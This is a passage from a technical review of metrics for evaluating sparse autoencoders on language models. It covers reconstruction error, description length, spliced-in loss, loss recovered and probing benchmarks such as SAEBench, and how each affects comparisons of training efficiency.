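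Some of an SAE's reconstruction error could still be learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs, on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The clinical SAEs had a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear, meaning that a linear function of the activation could not predict it. The paper's interpretation is that too little of the general SAEs' capacity went to clinical features.

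The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, and describes the origin of the constant term as unresolved. The constant term matters for efficiency comparisons because two methods whose error is close to this floor will have nearly equal FVE, even if one has learned many more of the learnable features.

### Comparing SAEs of different widths

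Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" to train SAEs for the lowest MSE that a compute budget allows. This approach is standard for language models, whose predictions are what people use, but people use an SAE for its latents. Even at the same L0, a wider SAE can reach a lower error more easily because its code carries more information.

The code for one token consists of which latents are active and how strongly each one fires. There are M! / (32! (M − 32)!) ways to choose 32 latents out of M, and the base-2 logarithm of this number gives the bits needed to specify the choice. That is about 349 bits at a width of 24,576 and 445 bits at 196,608. At 7 bits per latent, the strengths add 224 bits at either width, for totals of about 573 and 669 bits, so the code at the larger width is about 96 bits longer.

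So the wider SAE gets 17% more information per token at the same L0. If it had to make do with 573 bits, it could use only 27 active latents instead of 32. (The calculation treats every set of latents as equally likely. Real latents differ widely in frequency, so a good code would need fewer bits.)

The size of this advantage depends on which latents can be active together, as well as on width. A Switch SAE with eight experts of 24,576 latents each also has 196,608 latents, but its 32 active latents all belong to the same expert. Specifying them takes 352 bits (3 for the expert and 349 for the latents within it) rather than 445. The objection is therefore weak when a Switch SAE beats a TopK SAE as wide as one of its experts, because the Switch SAE's advantage is only 3 bits.

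The infinitely wide lookup table described earlier is the extreme case of this problem. It scores perfectly because neither MSE nor L0 includes the bits needed to identify which latent fired.

### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to count those bits. They define the description length of an SAE as the number of bits needed to send activations to someone else using its code, and they prefer the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet a fixed error tolerance. A simple upper bound per token is

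description length ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ M)

where B is the number of bits for each latent's strength. The decoder has to be sent too, but only once, so its share per token is small for a large dataset.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, the bound is 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 entries directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A lookup table with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens needs 128 × log₂(50,257), or about 1,999 bits, to name the latent, and 7 more for its strength. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, which is 7 times 1,999, but its formula adds the 7.) The lookup table therefore needs more bits than the SAE, despite its L0 of 1. The comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing except rounding error.

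Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and L0 values to the same error, reduced the precision of the latents as far as the tolerance allowed, and calculated the length of each code. The latents of the widest and sparsest SAEs looked like whole digits from the dataset, while those of the narrow, dense ones looked like small fragments. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

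Description length can also penalise unnecessary latents. Suppose two independent features each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can use one latent for each feature, or it can use three latents, one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together. The three-latent option always has a lower L0, here 0.19 instead of 0.20, but it has a longer description length because specifying which latents fired takes 0.954 bits per token instead of 0.938.

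This protection fails when features are correlated. If both features occur together on 5% of tokens instead of 1%, the three-latent code takes 0.859 bits and the pair still takes 0.938, so the split now has the shorter description length.

Description length can also reward feature absorption. Suppose 10% of tokens are female words and 2% are the name "Lily". If one latent fires on all female words and a second fires on "Lily", the code takes 0.610 bits per token. If the general latent stops firing on "Lily", the code takes only 0.544 bits, so the SAE whose general latent is less reliable has the shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a hierarchical code, which encodes whether the token is "Lily" only when the general latent is active, is shorter than either (0.541 bits here). But an ordinary SAE has no such hierarchy, and the standard calculation adds up the bits for each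 latent separately.

A short code also doesn't guarantee latents that a person can understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement, independent additivity, which means that each latent can be understood without knowing which others are active. The result also depends on the chosen error tolerance and numerical precision. Finding the shortest description requires training a set of SAEs to the same error, which adds a lot of compute to a study of training efficiency.

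Measuring MSE at equal width and L0 is simpler and is enough for most efficiency comparisons. If the widths must differ, the bit count gives a rough estimate of how far to lower the wider SAE's L0 to compensate.

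## The language model's loss with the reconstruction spliced in

Squared error weights every direction equally, but some directions affect the language model's predictions more than others, so two reconstructions with equal error can change those predictions by very different amounts. Spliced-in loss measures this effect directly, because it is the model's loss when the rest of the model runs on the reconstruction instead of the original activations.

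### How the measurement works

The experimenter first runs the model normally on held-out text and records the probability it gives to every possible next token. In a second run, the experimenter pauses at the chosen layer, passes each activation through the SAE, puts the reconstructions in place of the originals and lets the later layers finish. This produces a second set of probabilities to compare with the first. (The same two runs can also supply a training objective, as in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025).)

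The usual comparison uses cross-entropy, the loss that developers train language models to minimise. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.5 with the original activation and 0.4 with the reconstruction, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Averaging over many tokens gives

added loss = spliced-in loss − intact loss

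Papers also call this increase in loss delta cross-entropy or delta LM loss, but *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) uses the similar term "added cross-entropy" for the increase divided by the intact model's loss. When Delisle and Tan spliced a TopK SAE into GPT-2, the loss rose by 0.081 nats from 3.96, which would be 0.020 by that definition. An increase of 0.1 nats multiplies the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, by about 1.105.

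Measuring the spliced loss takes little compute on a small model. One pass of GPT-2 small over a million tokens takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or 0.13% of the training run in the earlier GPT-2 example. But unlike MSE, the spliced loss requires a separate pass through the language model for each SAE. It also depends on whether the reconstruction replaces the huge activation at the start-of-text token, so a paper that reports the loss should state how it handled that position.

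### Added loss and KL divergence

Added loss depends only on the probability given to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the intact model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3 and "sofa" 0.2, and splicing in the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the text continues with "mat", the added loss is zero, even though "sofa" is now more probable than "floor". If the text continues with "sofa", the loss falls by 0.69 nats, so the splice appears to improve the model.

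Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole set of probabilities:

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the intact model's probability for a token, q is the probability after splicing, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. In the example it is 0.3 ln 3 + 0.2 ln 0.5 = 0.19 nats, whatever the next token turns out to be. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical.

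The two measures have the same average if the intact model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. "Mat", "floor" and "sofa" would then add 0, 1.10 and −0.69 nats on 50%, 30% and 20% of occasions, averaging 0.19 nats. The two averages can differ when the test text is unlike the model's training text. At one attention site in Gemma-7B, an earlier Google model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that some SAEs brought the loss below the intact model's. They traced this to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's pretraining data. Even replacing the activation with its average lowered the loss there.

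KL divergence would have counted those changes against the autoencoder, because it measures how far the predictions move from the original model's, whether or not the move improves them. Someone studying the model usually wants to measure this faithfulness. KL also tends to need less text for a stable average, since it doesn't depend on which token happened to come next.

The added loss and the KL divergence are both averages over tokens, so an SAE that destroys an ability the language model rarely uses can score almost as well as one that preserves it. Neither measures anything about the latents themselves, so a lookup table with a separate latent for every activation would have no added loss and a KL divergence of zero.

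### Loss recovered and its baselines

It is hard to tell whether 0.3 nats is a lot, so many papers rescale the added loss:

loss recovered = 1 − (spliced-in loss − intact loss) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

The ablated loss is the model's loss when the experimenter removes all of the activation's information. Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the average activation. Zero ablation became the common choice partly for continuity with Anthropic's early work. *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) still use it, though the latter also reports the raw added loss.

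Zeroing the residual stream is an extremely weak baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Gemma-7B has a loss of 2.54 nats when intact and 19.59 when its residual stream is zeroed at layer 20. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5 nats, so the zeroed model does much worse than guessing.

Mean ablation does less damage than zero ablation. The later layers receive the same vector at every token, so the model's predictions can't depend on the context, but they may still give common tokens higher probability. The table below assumes a mean-ablated loss of 8.00, which is invented, while the intact and zero-ablated losses are real. It compares three hypothetical SAEs with a trivial one that always returns the mean.

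| Reconstruction | Spliced-in loss | Added loss | Recovered, zero ablation | Recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the mean | 8.00 | 5.46 | 68.0% | 0% |
| SAE A | 4.24 | 1.70 | 90.0% | 68.9% |
| SAE B | 2.88 | 0.34 | 98.0% | 93.8% |
| SAE C | 2.71 | 0.17 | 99.0% | 96.9% |

With zero ablation as the baseline, an SAE that has learned nothing about individual tokens scores 68%. SAE A scores 90% even though it multiplies the model's perplexity by 5.5. SAEs B and C have nearly equal scores, but B increases the model's loss by twice as much as C. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider mean ablation better justified because the score then approaches zero as L0 does.

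The compressed scale matters for claims that a more efficient SAE keeps its quality. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reduces the number of weights to learn by giving each latent's direction only d nonzero entries. It reports that loss recovered, measured against zero ablation, stays high on Pythia-70M at small values of d. Loss recovered can stay high even when the added loss increases severalfold, so the raw losses would be better evidence.

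Loss recovered also can't be compared across sites in the network. Besides the residual stream, SAEs often reconstruct the outputs of a layer's attention component, which moves information between tokens, and its MLP, which processes each token separately. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a score of 98% corresponds to very different increases in the language model's loss depending on the site.

| Site | Loss after zeroing | Added loss at 98% recovered |
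|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 0.34 |
| MLP output | 2.69 | 0.003 |
| Attention output | 2.57 | 0.0006 |

The percentage of loss recovered also depends on the layer. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 27 raises the loss to 26.11, so an added loss of 0.1 nats would count as 99.6% recovered there but only 31% at layer 20. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting raw added loss instead, which avoids this problem and measures the effect on the whole model. But a low added loss is weak evidence of a good reconstruction at an attention site where removing the component completely would add only 0.03 nats. The percentage recovered measures how much of the component's contribution the reconstruction preserves.

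None of this affects the ratio of two methods' training efficiency, provided both use the same model, site and text. For a fixed site, added loss and both versions of loss recovered are straight-line functions of one another. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that switching between them would change only the axis labels on their plots.

### Loss expressed as pretraining compute

Gao and colleagues spliced their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 and measured 98.2% loss recovered against zero ablation. They thought this number gave too favourable an impression, so they proposed another measure based on the pretraining compute a language model would need to match the loss of the spliced model. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE was equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

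Both numbers can be right. In Gemma-7B, zeroing the residual stream adds between 10 and 28 nats of loss depending on the layer, so a missing 1.8% would be 0.18 to 0.50 nats. That is a large increase by the standards of language-model training. If the reducible part of a model's loss is 2 nats and is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, cutting compute to a tenth adds only 0.24 nats. The 2 nats and the exponent are illustrative, not measurements of GPT-4. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens throughout, which they acknowledge may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

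Leo Gao also suggested the idea to the Gated SAE team, remarking that GPT-2 would probably "recover" 90% of GPT-4's loss on the zero-ablation scale. They shared his low opinion of zero ablation, but one of them raised two objections to his alternative. The first was that it takes a lot of work to compute, because it requires the losses of smaller language models as well as the SAE and its language model. The second was that it transfers poorly between sites, because splicing an SAE into the residual stream typically raises the loss much more than splicing one into an attention layer.

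Gao replied that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. He also thought any reconstruction-based measure would have trouble across sites, because different parts of a model carry different information. The Gated SAE author withdrew the objection about sites, accepting that one could rescale the compute figure. But he or she still saw the measure as a useful, compute-intensive addition to loss recovered, not a replacement for it.

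The remaining practical difficulty is precision. With an exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in the reducible loss changes the compute estimate by about 22%, so the scaling curve for the language models has to be very accurate. A figure like 10% is therefore better treated as a rough estimate than as a score for ranking SAEs.

The compute-equivalent measure is most useful for deciding whether an SAE is good enough to stand in for the model. It is unnecessary for finding the ratio of compute used by two SAE training methods, because the raw loss gives the same ratio without fitting a curve. The measure is also easy to confuse with that ratio, but it counts compute for pretraining the language model, not for training the SAE.

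### Why equal error can give unequal loss

Let δ be the reconstruction error x̂ − x. The squared error is δᵀδ, which depends only on the length of δ. For small errors, the effect on predictions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

where the matrix G describes how strongly the model's output responds to each direction at that activation. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) uses this matrix, called the pullback Fisher–Rao metric, to describe the mismatch between what SAEs minimise and what the model's predictions depend on.

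Suppose an activation has two entries and G is diagonal, with values 10 and 0.1. An error of (0.1, 0) gives a KL of 0.05 nats, and an error of (0, 0.1) gives 0.0005 nats. Both have a squared error of 0.01, but the first gives a KL 100 times as large. G also changes from token to token, so no single reweighting of the entries would make the squared error track the KL on every token.

SAE errors seem to point in fairly harmful directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated an earlier experiment that compared each reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed GPT-2's predictions significantly more. But a completely random direction is a rather weak comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. With random directions that matched the covariance of real activations,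 or were built from real activations, most of the gap usually disappeared. At layer 6 the SAEs did about as much damage as the covariance-matched errors, but results at other layers differed considerably. So SAE errors fall largely in directions the model uses, but they may not be otherwise unusual.

### Where MSE and loss agree

The mismatch matters least when the SAEs being compared differ only in size. Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed, trained SAEs of different widths, and found a clean power law between MSE and both KL and added loss. Within such a family, MSE predicts the loss well, and the two measures rank the SAEs in the same order.

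The relation between MSE and the language model's loss may no longer hold when the number of active latents changes. Gao and colleagues ran TopK SAEs with values of k different from the one used in training. MSE kept improving at values slightly above the training value, then became substantially worse, while the language model's loss changed less. A curve fitted to SAEs at their training k would therefore overestimate the damage to the loss. He and colleagues found the opposite in the Qwen3-1.7B experiments described earlier, where training with a higher L0 improved the loss but barely changed explained variance.

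Changing the activation function also changes the relation between MSE and loss. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU and several newer designs at a width of 131,072, and TopK's lead over earlier methods was larger on loss than on MSE. In a second comparison at a fixed L0 of 128, TopK had a lower loss than the others even at equal MSE. They found the same pattern on GPT-4, but were less confident in those runs.

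Shrinkage explains part of this. Gao and colleagues froze each SAE's decoder and its selection of active latents, then adjusted only how strongly those latents fired. This mostly strengthened the ReLU latents and noticeably improved both MSE and loss, but TopK still did better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a learned rescaling and shift to a ReLU SAE trained on a one-layer model. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage in loss recovered. The newer designs evidently also select better latents or learn better directions.

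*Mind the Tail* (2026) found a similar result with SAEs trained on DINOv3-B, an image encoder, measuring KL on the encoder's predictions for ImageNet photographs. A TopK SAE with 32 active latents had a higher MSE than a ReLU SAE with about 151 (0.26 against 0.22) but a lower KL (0.21 against 0.24). The comparison is loose because the two differ so much in L0, and all the SAEs were also trained with a Matryoshka loss. Still, someone selecting by MSE would have picked the ReLU SAE, which had a worse KL and almost five times as many active latents.

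### What this does to TopK's cost advantage

Suppose that, at fixed L0, added loss and MSE follow

added loss = c × MSE^s

with the same exponent s for both methods but a smaller constant c for TopK. Suppose also that MSE falls as compute to the power −b, again with the same b and no floor. The cost ratio of TopK over ReLU at equal loss is then

R_loss = R_MSE × (c_ReLU / c_TopK)^(1/(sb))

Gao and colleagues plot the gap as curves, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If s = 1, b = 0.1, and a ReLU SAE adds 10% more loss than a TopK SAE at equal MSE, then measuring by loss instead of MSE multiplies the ratio of ReLU's compute to TopK's by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. A threefold saving would become nearly eightfold. If s were 1.5, the multiplier would be 1.9. The true curves are less regular, since TopK's error also falls more steeply with width than ReLU's, but MSE clearly understates how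 much compute TopK saves for someone who needs the spliced model to behave like the original.

This doesn't necessarily hold for every variant of TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK's lead over JumpReLU on reconstruction error mostly did not carry over to the model's loss. In that comparison, a training-compute ratio above 1 at equal MSE could easily be below 1 at equal loss.

### Evidence from newer models

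Delisle and Tan (2026) extended the comparison to models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance and added 0.115 nats to the loss, while their SAE for Gemma-2-9B explained only 93.3% but added less, 0.080 nats. Much of the difference in explained variance comes from the dominant direction, PC1, but measuring error outside PC1 doesn't make the models comparable either. Llama-3.1-8B had more than twice as much of this error as Pythia-70M (0.255 against 0.113) but about half the added loss.

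Within one model, the two measures can disagree about how much a change of method helps. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations before training, had the SAE reconstruct the rest, and added PC1 back before splicing. The table shows how much this reduced each kind of damage.

| Model | Reduction in error outside PC1 | Reduction in added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.9% | 43.8% |
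| Pythia-6.9B | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| GPT-2 | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% | 2.8% |

In most of these models the loss improved much more than the error did, possibly because the change helped most on a few important tokens. In GPT-2, tokens with very large activations make up 1.4% of the text, and their error outside PC1 fell by 57%, compared with 2% for the rest. Other tokens attend heavily to these tokens, so errors in them could spread to the others, but Delisle and Tan didn't test whether this explains the improvement in loss.

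The loss figures come from one SAE of each kind per model and about 18,000 predictions, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. The modified SAE also uses one more coefficient than the standard one, for PC1.

He and colleagues found that the site and layer affect loss more than they affect explained variance. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream and on MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse around layers 2 to 4, and improved again in deeper layers, while explained variance stayed substantial almost throughout. SAEs on attention outputs preserved performance less well than the others. This is surprising if the score is a raw added loss, since attention outputs usually affect the loss least, but less surprising if the score is relative to an ablation baseline. On attention outputs, the wider SAEs (65,000 latents against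 16,000) were also less stable at the same L0, so spending more compute on width didn't reliably improve the loss.

The Pythia-6.9B figures show how much an efficiency claim can depend on the choice of measure. If error and added loss were both proportional to compute raised to the power −0.1, a 1.9% reduction in error would be equivalent to using 1.2 times the compute, and a 10.6% reduction in added loss would be equivalent to using 3.1 times.

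## Probing and intervention scores on known concepts

Reconstruction error and spliced-in loss measure the quality of an SAE's reconstructions. Tests on labelled concepts evaluate its latents instead. Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can predict a concept from only a few latents, and intervention scores measure the effects of editing latents.

### How sparse probing works

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activity. To test an SAE on sentiment, for example, the experimenter runs the language model on reviews marked as positive or negative and passes the activations through the SAE's encoder. A review has many tokens, so the experimenter averages each latent's activation over them to get one value per review. The next step is to compute, for each latent,

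difference = |mean value on positive reviews − mean value on negative reviews|

and keep the k latents with the largest differences. The experimenter then trains a logistic regression on those k values and tests it on new reviews. High accuracy at a small k means that a few latents capture the concept.

Suppose an SAE has three latents and the training set has four positive and four negative reviews.

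| Latent | Values on positive reviews | Values on negative reviews | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 2.0, 1.6, 0, 1.2 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.1 |
| Complaints | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Prices | 3.0, 0, 2.0, 3.0 | 2.0, 3.0, 0, 1.0 | 0.5 |

With k = 1, the probe uses only the praise latent. If it predicts "positive" when that latent's activation is above 0.8, it classifies seven of the eight reviews correctly and misses the positive review on which the latent didn't fire. With k = 2, the probe also uses the complaints latent. If it predicts "positive" when praise minus complaints is above −0.2, it classifies all eight correctly.

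Of four new reviews, two are positive, with praise and complaint values of (1.4, 0) and (0, 0), and two are negative, with values of (0, 0.7) and (1.0, 0.9). The single-latent probe gets two right, a score of 50%, and the two-latent probe gets three right, a score of 75%.

A weakness of the selection rule is that it depends on how strongly latents fire. If the prices latent fired three times as strongly, its difference would be 1.5 and the rule would pick it first, even though no threshold on it classifies more than five of the eight training reviews correctly. Karvonen and colleagues still use the rule because it is simple and earlier work found that it did about as well as more complex rules.

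### Three versions of the test

Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's occupation. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to each latent and recorded the lowest cross-entropy loss. Guessing on a balanced task gives a loss of 0.69. On GPT-4, the best single entries of the raw activation vector gave an average loss of 0.60, and the SAEs gave lower losses.

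Their probes use each latent's value before TopK sets most values to zero. That value is a linear function of the activation, so the score measures whether some encoder direction lines up with the concept, not whether the latent fires at the right times. The score improved during training, but in the 16-million-latent SAE the features the probes test for began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, so a comparison that stopped earlier would have missed them.

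SAEBench has 35 tasks from five datasets. They cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in European Parliament proceedings, programming languages in GitHub code, and topics in news articles. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens, and k is 1, 2 or 5.

The largest version, from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), has 113 tasks, including hard ones such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page. It probes only the last token of each text, and its main score is AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The sae-probes package, documented in *SAE Probes Benchmark*, runs these tasks on any SAE that the SAELens library can load. SAEBench added this version after its own publication, according to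 *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026).

| | OpenAI's probes | SAEBench | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 61 | 35 | 113 |
| Latents per probe | 1 | 1, 2 or 5 | Set by the user |
| Value the probe sees | Before zeroing | Average over the text | At the last token |
| How latents are chosen | Lowest loss | Largest difference in means | Largest difference in means |
| Score | Cross-entropy loss | Accuracy | AUC, F1 or accuracy |

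The choice of probing benchmark version can affect a comparison. Chanin ran two versions on Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using one latent per probe. On sae-probes, an SAE with about 16,000 latents and one with about 65,000 both had an accuracy of 0.763. On SAEBench's original tasks, the narrower SAE scored 0.756 and the wider one 0.722, though noise alone might produce a gap about that large.

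### The design of SAEBench

SAEBench includes a set of tests and over 200 SAEs trained by Karvonen and colleagues. The SAEs cover seven designs: ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka BatchTopK, and P-anneal, which changes the sparsity penalty. They trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. They used activations from one middle layer of either Gemma 2 2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M.

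SAEBench trained all its SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, which makes it easy to compare designs at equal width. But the widest SAEs used about 16 times as much training compute as the narrowest, so comparisons between widths are not at equal compute.

Each SAE is scored on loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, feature absorption, the three intervention scores below, and an unlearning test. The unlearning test checks whether suppressing a few latents removes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology but leaves its other knowledge intact. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the eight scores into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary. Sparse probing is among the quickest to run, taking about 3 minutes per SAE on an RTX 3090 GPU after 15 minutes of setup, while RAVEL is the slowest at 45 minutes per SAE.

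The scores that rely on labelled concepts were quite different on the two language models. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to Pythia-160M having weaker representations of concepts such as professions and spelling. Researchers often test new training methods on very small models to save compute, but concept scores from these models may not carry over to larger ones.

### Intervention scores

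Sparse probing does not use the decoder. A probe can also succeed with one good latent even if the concept is spread over 50 others, and editing that one latent would then not remove the concept. Intervention scores measure whether editing a small group of latents changes one concept without changing others.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The experimenter trains it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The experimenter then finds the latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, sets them to zero, and tests the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

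SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 0.62 to 0.76 and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.97, SCR is 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4. A high score requires the SAE to represent gender and profession in separate latents.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to datasets without a built-in correlation. The experimenter trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist, and sets the most relevant latents for one class to zero. TPP is the average fall in accuracy of the probe for that class minus the average fall for the other probes. If removing the dentist latents costs the dentist probe 0.20 and the others 0.02, the score is 0.18. (The formula in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign, which would make good scores negative.)

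RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests how well edits to an SAE's latents change what the language model predicts. For example, the experimenter replaces the values of some latents active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo", to try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still predicting that people there speak French. A trained mask selects which latents to swap. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the other attributes stay the same. For one 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin measured 0.68 for the first and 0.74 for the second, an average of 0.71. A supervised method with more trained parameters reached 0.87 in Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

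SCR and TPP need only stored activations. Both add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, so poor reconstruction doesn't directly lower the score. RAVEL omits the error because adding it back made the scores slightly worse, so its scores depend on reconstruction as well as on how the latents divide up concepts. Chanin advises against ranking SAEs by SCR or TPP because both failed basic validity checks.

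### ReLU does worst on one measure and best on another

On Gemma 2 2B at a width of 65,000, ReLU SAEs had the worst loss recovered of the seven designs, but those with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent probing scores. ReLU would therefore look like a waste of compute to someone who needs the spliced model to behave like the original, but it might look like a better use of compute than the newer designs to someone who wants one latent per labelled concept.

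This result warrants caution because an L0 above 200 is outside the usual range, and because probing scores differ little between designs, so ReLU's lead may be small. Gao and colleagues also found that TopK generally beat ReLU on their probes with GPT-2 small. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the language models, the tasks and the probes' inputs were all different.

The ranking of ReLU SAEs also depends on how they are trained. In SAEBench's first release, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues then switched to a newer training recipe for ReLU, and the resulting SAEs had the most absorption. They believe the earlier SAEs looked better than they were because many of their latents were dead. Reports of training efficiency relative to a ReLU baseline should therefore state which recipe the baseline used.

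### Why L0 has to match

Concept scores change with L0 even when the training method stays the same. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes. Gao and colleagues found that probe scores first improved and then worsened as the number of active latents increased. In SAEBench, TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400, while probing and SCR scores sometimes peaked at a moderate L0.

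A difference in L0 can look like a gain in compute efficiency. Suppose the baseline's probing accuracy rises by 0.005 each time training compute doubles and by 0.01 each time L0 doubles. Suppose also that a new method has no real advantage, but its trained SAE has an L0 of 80 and the baseline's has 40. The new SAE scores 0.01 higher because of its higher L0. The baseline would need two doublings of compute to gain the same 0.01, so the new method appears to be four times as efficient.

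This is a practical risk with ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU, since the experimenter can't set their L0 directly. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs of each kind at L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the whole curves. This also helps separate real differences from noise, because a real improvement should appear at more than one L0.

### Labelled concepts cover little of the SAE

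A single-latent probe uses one latent per task. SAEBench has 35 tasks, so it scores at most 35 of an SAE's 65,000 latents, or about 0.05%. The limit for sae-probes is 113 latents, or 0.17%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in all the scores that need labels.

One defence of the tests is that the training objective contains no labels, so a method has no direct way to favour the tested concepts. If the concepts were a representative sample, even a few dozen could show which SAE is better. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that designs with nested groups of latents beat the others by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption, a gap large enough to see despite the small number of concepts.

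The tested concepts are not representative. Languages, professions and sentiment are common in text, and people have labelled them because they are obvious. A more efficient training method that learned common features well and rare ones badly could match the baseline on every task. Probing can therefore reveal damage to common concepts, but not whether the method has preserved the rest.

### A narrow range of scores makes cost ratios unstable

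Karvonen and colleagues found that probing scores fell within a narrow range and barely distinguished designs, widths or sparsity levels. As a baseline, Chanin tested an SAE with random weights and the same L0 as a trained one. With five latents per probe, the random SAE reached an accuracy of 0.74 and the trained one 0.86. Reasonably good SAEs can differ from each other by only a small part of that 0.12 gap.

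Small differences in score can then mean large differences in compute. If accuracy rises by s each time compute doubles, and the new method leads by Δ at equal compute, the cost ratio is

R = 2^(Δ/s)

With s = 0.005 and a lead of 0.010, R is 4. If the measured lead may be off by up to 0.005 in either direction, R could be anywhere from 2 to 8. If it may be off by up to 0.010, R could be anywhere from 1 to 16, so the data wouldn't show whether the method saves anything. Rescaling the score so that the random SAE gets zero would not help, since the ratio doesn't depend on the score's units.

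In practice s may be very small. When Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs at several points during training, many of the measures were close to their final values after 50 million of the 500 million tokens. They caution that small gains in a score may reflect large improvements in the latents. If so, the last 90% of the compute may improve the latents in ways that barely change these scores.

Extra width also hardly affected probing when Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents on Gemma 2 9B. The widest SAE takes about 64 times as much compute per token as the narrowest, for almost no benefit by this measure. Reporting the difference in score at equal compute and equal L0 is better than converting it into a ratio.

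### Ordinary probes often do better

A probe on k SAE latents easily outperforms a probe on k raw entries of the activation vector. On Gemma 2 2B in SAEBench, a probe on a few raw entries scores only 0.65. But probes don't need to be limited to a few entries in practice, and logistic regression on the whole activation is a stronger baseline.

In their 113-task study, Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to beat probes on the full activation when data was poor. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that latents that already stand for meaningful concepts should help most when a probe on the full activation is hard to learn. To test this, the researchers simulated someone who chooses among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, by validation score on each dataset. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether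 the chosen method did better on test data.

With plenty of data, adding SAE probes to the simulated user's options slightly lowered average test performance. The user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. An extra option can lower test performance because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by luck. SAE probes also gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. With up to half the training labels corrupted, they did no better than logistic regression.

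SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, probes were trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English text and tested on other languages. The SAE probe used eight latents, some of them irrelevant, such as one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent for mentions of living rooms raised the AUC by 0.024.

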